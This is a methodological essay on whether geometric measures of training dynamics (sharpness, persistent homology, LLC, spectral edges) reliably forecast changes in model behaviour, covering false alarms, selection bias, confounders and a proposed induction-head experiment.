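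In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) looked for an earlier signal in the shape of the activations. Persistent homology treats the activations for a set of prompts as points. It connects points that lie within a certain distance of one another, gradually increases that distance, and records the distances at which clusters merge and loops appear and disappear. They fine-tuned four models on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture of both, and measured how much this record changed between successive checkpoints. For comparison, they measured how much the models' next-token probabilities changed over the same intervals.

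In nine runs across three models, the change in shape peaked one checkpoint before the change in outputs in five runs and at the same checkpoint in the other four. But one checkpoint is only five steps, the smallest lead the experiment could detect, and both peaks came within the first 20 steps. A live monitor would also lose most or all of that lead while waiting to confirm the peak.

The early peak is a poor guide to refusals. In the three models that had not been trained to follow instructions, refusals of harmful prompts stayed near 2 or 3 per cent (one or two of 60 prompts), although the same burst of change occurred. In the fourth, an instruction-trained model, refusals rose to between 8 and 40 per cent, depending on the data. When Malhotra and colleagues repeated the early part of training with three seeds on the other three models, they could not use the burst to tell training on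 helpful answers from training on harmless ones. Simpler statistics, such as how far the centre of the cloud had moved, showed the same initial burst, though the topological measure stayed high for longer.

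## What a change that comes first must still show

In several of the experiments so far, a geometric change came before a change in behaviour, but coming first is not enough to make it a warning. The table compares the seven sets of experiments on whether the geometric change came first and on three further tests.

| Measure | Event | Order found | Runs without the event | Against a cheap baseline | Intervention |
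|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe, task-specific curvature | Learning eight tasks | First on hard tasks | Almost none | End of warm-up does as well | Freezing layers, inconclusive |
| Commutator defect | Grokking | First wherever detected | Defect grows there too | Not compared | Effect differs by task |
| LLC | Developmental stages | Roughly together | None | Loss shows two of four boundaries | None |
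| Sharpness | Loss spikes | First, by a few to hundreds of steps | Often above the limit without a spike | Loss curve warns well; sharpness not in that test | Breaching the limit causes spikes |
| Loss barriers | Choice of strategy | Not tested | None | Distance between weights does as well | Tiny early changes alter the basin |
| Spectral edge | Change in validation loss | Depends on the window | None | No practical gain over the loss | None |
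| Sensitive directions, turns in the weights | Loss of safe behaviour | No reliable lead | Some harmless fine-tuning | Activations do better than size of weight change | Curvature helps with repair |

The evidence is thinnest in the columns on runs without the event and on baselines. In the later version of Billa's study, for example, the networks learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and size. One of the two exceptions comes from a run that Billa stopped early. The other, the hardest multiplication level in the smallest network, is the only combination that a network had time to learn but did not, and RankMe collapsed on multiplication there as well. Billa concludes that RankMe shows whether an ability is coming, though not when. One such failure is too few to support this conclusion, and the collapse on multiplication is evidence against it.

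### Runs chosen because something happened

Suppose sharpness jumps noticeably at a random 10 per cent of checkpoints. A researcher takes runs that learned addition and looks for a jump in the 20 checkpoints before each network learned it. The researcher will find at least one in about 88 per cent of the runs ($1-0.9^{20}$), even though sharpness has nothing to do with addition. Searching 20 checkpoints in runs that never learned addition would find a jump just as often, but the researcher won't see this if the study includes only successful runs.

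The mistake is to treat the probability of a signal given the event as the probability of the event given the signal, which in court is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives a legal example in which the evidence had a probability of 0.996 if the suspect was guilty. A jury cannot work out how likely guilt is from that number alone.

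In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) found the same problem in ecology. Ecologists look for signs that a lake or a reef is about to collapse, such as rising variance or slower recovery from disturbances, and often test these signs on historical records of collapses. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems whose conditions never changed. Of 1,000 runs, 266 collapsed by chance, and the usual warning statistics gave too many false positives on those runs. This makes sense because a system that collapses by chance first has to drift a long way from its normal state, so selecting records of collapses also selects records that contain a drift.

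In other fields, early warning signals have sometimes appeared without a sudden change and sometimes failed to appear before one. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that variability rose before every known market crash it examined, but also rose strongly seven times without a crash. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but never have a sudden transition. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, built simple ecological models that collapse without the usual signals. In these models, whether a signal appears depends on the direction in which the system becomes unstable, which researchers often learn only after the collapse.

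Machine-learning researchers, unlike ecologists, can repeat a training run, and Boettiger and Hastings note that replicated experiments avoid the selection problem. Researchers can also create runs in which the event is impossible. Howe did this in a second set of experiments, where the event was the formation of induction heads in two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language. The warning sign was attention to the previous token, which an induction head relies on. This warning sign is a property of a circuit, not of the loss landscape, but the design would work for either.

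Thirty of Howe's networks could learn induction. Ten others had no reason to learn it because they saw the same language without repeated passages, and five could not learn it because they had only one layer. The alarm went off before the event in all 30 networks and never in the other 15. Howe then designed a second language in which attention to the previous token is useful even without induction. The alarm went off in all ten runs on this language where induction was blocked, so the false-alarm rate of a single signal rose from zero to 100 per cent. When the alarm also required the first traces of copying at the same checkpoint, there were no false alarms in either language.

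### How many alarms are right

A signal can precede every change in behaviour and still give mostly false alarms. Suppose someone monitors 1,000 windows of training, and a change in behaviour follows 50 of them (5 per cent). The signal fires in all 50, but also in 30 per cent of the other 950, which is 285 false alarms. A change therefore follows only 50 of the 335 alarms, or 15 per cent.

The table gives the share of correct alarms for other cases, always assuming that the signal catches every change.

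| Windows followed by a change | False alarms in 30% of the others | In 5% | In 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 83% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 51% | 84% |
| 1% | 3% | 17% | 50% |

Predicting rare events therefore requires a very low false-alarm rate. Raising the alarm threshold usually achieves this, but more events are then missed or caught later. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, recommend plotting this trade-off for every possible threshold. They found that common ecological indicators had severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. They also point out that transitions caused by an outside shock cannot be forecast from a gradual trend. A sudden switch to different training text is a shock of this kind.

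The false-alarm rate also depends on whether one counts checkpoints or runs. A monitor with false alarms at 2 per cent of checkpoints would raise at least one in 64 per cent of runs with 50 checkpoints, if the alarms were independent. A record without false alarms is weak evidence of a low rate when there were few chances for one. Zero alarms in Howe's 33 blocked runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent per run. For the 12 fine-tuning runs of Nghiem and colleagues that stayed safe throughout, the upper limit is about 22 per cent. Those 12 runs all used the same dataset, so they provide little evidence about false alarms on other kinds of harmless data.

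### Common causes

Even a perfect forecast does not show that geometry affects behaviour. Suppose the learning rate sets the pace of training. In a run with relative learning rate $r$, sharpness peaks at step $1{,}000/r$ and the network learns addition at step $3{,}000/r$. Across runs with different learning rates, the peak always comes first, and multiplying its date by three gives the exact date of learning. The causal diagram could still be

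$$\text{geometry}\;\leftarrow\;\text{learning rate}\;\rightarrow\;\text{behaviour},$$

with no arrow from geometry to behaviour. The chain

$$\text{learning rate}\;\rightarrow\;\text{geometry}\;\rightarrow\;\text{behaviour}$$

would produce exactly the same dates. Order in time rules out an effect of the later change on the earlier one, but it cannot decide between these two diagrams.

Weight decay can cause the same problem as the learning rate. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), a second paper on the spectrum of weight updates, reports that a change in the spectral gap preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and appeared in only one of 24 runs without it. The training configuration is enough to separate the two groups without measuring the gap, so this comparison with uneventful runs, which other studies lack, is weaker than it looks.

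The measure may reflect the weight decay setting instead of predicting grokking. In Xu's arithmetic networks, the ratio that defines the gap averaged 1.40 before grokking in runs with weight decay and 2.83 in runs without, and the two ranges did not overlap. A fairer comparison would use the two arithmetic operations that never grok even with weight decay, but Xu's table of these gaps covers only the four that do.

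Longer sequences of events have the same weakness. In one run on modular addition, Xu dates six successive changes, starting with a narrowing gap between singular values of the attention weights at step 1,400. The commutator defect rises at step 2,000, and the network groks at step 3,100. Xu proposes that near-equal singular values make the network's internal directions unstable, and that grokking follows when one direction becomes dominant. This is possible, but weight decay acts on the network throughout and would produce a similar sequence if it drove all six quantities and each crossed its threshold at a different time.

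Data order can also be a common cause in runs with the same settings. If one seed puts many long sums early in training, curvature and addition accuracy may both change early in that run, through different weights. Comparing seeds at fixed settings removes the influence of the learning rate and weight decay, but not that of data order. Training several networks with different starting weights on each data order would show how much of the variation in the timing of both changes comes from data order.

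### What an intervention on geometry changes

Researchers can try to choose between the diagrams by changing the geometry and checking whether behaviour changes too, but they can't set sharpness directly. They have to alter the weights, the gradients or the optimiser, and each of these can affect learning in ways that don't involve sharpness. For example, Xu's restriction of the gradient also limits where the network can move. If learning then slows down, the restriction caused the delay, but not necessarily by changing the geometry.

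Rescaling a network's weights and adjusting their learning rates to match can change sharpness without changing behaviour. In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, we can multiply the starting value of $a$ by 10 and divide that of $b$ by 10, then make the learning rate 100 times as large for $a$ and 100 times as small for $b$. Under plain gradient descent, the product $ab$ is the same at every step as in the original run, so the two networks behave identically throughout training. Yet the rescaled run can end about 50 times as sharp, so raw sharpness cannot be the cause of that behaviour. Curvature relative to step size could be the cause, because it is the same in both runs.

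For other measures, a useful control would disturb the optimiser just as much without changing the measure. If pushing the weights in one direction raises the commutator defect and speeds up grokking, equally large pushes that leave the defect unchanged should not speed it up. It also helps to check what else the intervention changed. Karlov and Kravatskiy used a log of the weights' overall size to estimate how many dimensions are needed to describe how that size varies. The estimate fell both when they froze most layers of an image classifier and when they set half of the weights in a smaller classifier to zero, even though freezing concentrated the updates in fewer directions and removing weights spread them over more.

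### Baselines that cost almost nothing

A geometric measure is worth computing only if it improves on the forecasts a developer can already make. The forecast that requires the least compute is the step at which earlier runs learned the task. In Howe's 30 networks, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a fixed forecast from the middle of that range could be wrong by up to 875 steps. Forecasts from the previous-token signal used intervals about 300 steps wide, and these contained the event in all 15 held-out runs, so the signal clearly carried information about individual runs.

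Whether the previous-token signal outperforms the loss curve depends on the measure. Howe chose the best loss threshold in hindsight, and it ranked the runs by date of learning as well as the signal did, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for each. But the loss crossed its threshold a median of 50 steps before the event, compared with 975 steps for the signal. Howe had planned to compare only correlations and acknowledges that this was the wrong test, because a rule that detects an event as it happens also ranks the runs very well. Any comparison of precursors should report both the lead and the correlation.

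Elaborate measures often do worse than simple ones. The roughness of the loss curve detected 23 loss spikes. Karlov and Kravatskiy's dimension estimate, applied to the same curve, missed one of those spikes and raised just as many false alarms. In their small image classifier, the average step-to-step change in the size of the weights detected interventions in about half the time the dimension estimate took.

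Properties fixed before training can do even better. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts abrupt changes during the training of image networks. On CIFAR-10, the count had a correlation of 0.84 in absolute value with final accuracy, but network depth alone reached 0.93. The paper did not test sharpness or effective rank, so whether they would beat depth is unknown. On a different image dataset, another baseline, the gap between training and test accuracy, correlated perfectly with test accuracy, but only because training accuracy was close to 100 per cent in every run.

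Direct probes of the activations are a harder baseline, and they have to be scored on the same scale as the model. Just before the smallest of Billa's networks learned two-digit addition, it answered 43 per cent of the sums correctly, while a probe of its activations identified 75 per cent of the answer tokens. A network that gets each token right 75 per cent of the time, independently, gets a three-token answer entirely right 42 per cent of the time. The probe may therefore have found only what the network's own per-token accuracy would have shown, rather than knowledge that the network could not yet use.

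### Many measures, few runs

Researchers choose among measures, layers, thresholds, smoothing windows and lags, and each choice adds another chance of succeeding by accident. A measure with an even chance of leading or lagging on each of three tasks would lead on all three one time in eight. Billa tried 13 indicators. If 13 such measures were independent, at least one would lead on all three tasks 82 per cent of the time. If they were related, the figure would be lower but still far above 5 per cent.

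A measure can also look like a general precursor on two tasks but fail on a third. Xu tracked the share of the weights' movement that lies along its main direction. This share fell before grokking on modular arithmetic and bracket strings, but only after grokking on SCAN commands.

Statistical significance is weaker evidence than it may appear when most candidate measures are useless. According to *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, a result that just reaches the usual 5 per cent level has a 26 per cent risk of being false if the hypothesis had a prior probability of one in two, and a 76 per cent risk if it was one in ten. The prior probability seems likely to be even lower for a geometric measure picked from a long list.

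### In defence of weaker signals

Some of these requirements are too strict for some purposes. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but people still use it to forecast one. A company that trains many similar models with the same recipe could use a signal to predict which runs will learn a skill late, even if the signal and the late learning are linked only by a common cause. Intervening on the signal wouldn't improve that forecast.

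Such a signal can stop being useful when the training setup changes. In Howe's grokking runs on handwritten digits, the size of the weights gave useful warning under the original settings, but the median warning time fell to zero after Howe intervened on that size. A probe of what the network had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, although it was prone to false alarms where failing networks looked much like successful ones.

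A forecast can also work across some changes to the training recipe, even when the causes are unknown. Halving the learning rate or the batch size in Howe's language models more than doubled the time between the previous-token signal and induction. But across 80 runs with different settings, the signal appeared at a median of 84 per cent of the way to induction. Howe fixed a forecast based on this proportion in advance and tested it at a new learning rate, where it was right in all five runs. A shared clock would produce this kind of regularity, but the forecast was still useful.

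A measure can be useful even if it doesn't change before the model's behaviour does. Karlov and Kravatskiy trained a network to compress sentences into codes and then reconstruct each sentence from its code and the preceding words. Under a strong penalty on the codes, the reconstruction loss kept improving while the network almost stopped using them. Replacing a sentence's code with another sentence's hardly changed the predicted words. The dimension estimate from the loss series was lower in these runs, so it indicated a change that the average loss did not show. The standard deviation of the loss also fell. The LLC may be similarly useful for choosing which checkpoints to examine more closely. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) recommends using ecological signals in a similar way, to generate hypotheses to test by other means.

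### A test for a geometric warning

The experiment below would test whether geometric measures predict when small transformers learn induction. For the original study, Howe trained 118 language models on a single consumer graphics card. At the speeds Billa reports for a network of 405,000 weights, measuring the LLC at 200 checkpoints in each of 150 runs would take about four days, and measuring sharpness would take about eight hours.

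1. Fix the event before training. Howe's rule was an advantage of 2 nats (a unit of log-probability) on repeated text at two evaluations in a row. An absolute threshold is safer than half of the run's maximum, a kind of rule that Howe twice had to abandon.

2. Train 60 networks with identical settings and different seeds. Use 30 to choose the alarm thresholds and keep the other 30 for the test.

3. Train 90 networks that cannot learn induction, 30 for choosing thresholds and 60 for the test. Half should see text without repetition. The other half should learn something else that changes the same layers, as in Howe's second language. With 60 test runs and no false alarms, one can rule out a rate of 5 per cent or more per run.

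4. At every checkpoint, compute sharpness, the effective rank of the gradient covariance and the LLC on the repeated text alone, using no data from later in the run. Record the training step, the loss on the same text, its recent slope and the accuracy of a probe.

5. Choose one threshold for each signal, allowing false alarms in at most 5 per cent of the blocked runs. Give the baselines the same freedom as the geometric measures. Then publish the thresholds.

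6. Score the test runs once. Report the share of events caught, the median lead, the correlation between the dates of alarm and event, and the false alarms, for every signal tried. Then score again with geometry and behaviour taken from mismatched runs, to give a chance level.

7. Call a measure a useful warning if it catches at least 80 per cent of events with at least twice the median lead of the best baseline, and if adding it to the baselines makes forecasts of the date more accurate. It need not beat the previous-token signal, because a developer can only use that signal after someone has worked out the circuit.

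8. Repeat the test without adjusting anything on ten new networks at half the learning rate and ten at half the batch size, each with its own blocked runs.

9. Only if the measure passes, intervene on it in 20 new seeds, with an equally large disturbance that leaves the measure unchanged in 20 copies that start from the same weights and see the same data. A difference in the date of induction between the two groups would be evidence that the geometry itself matters.
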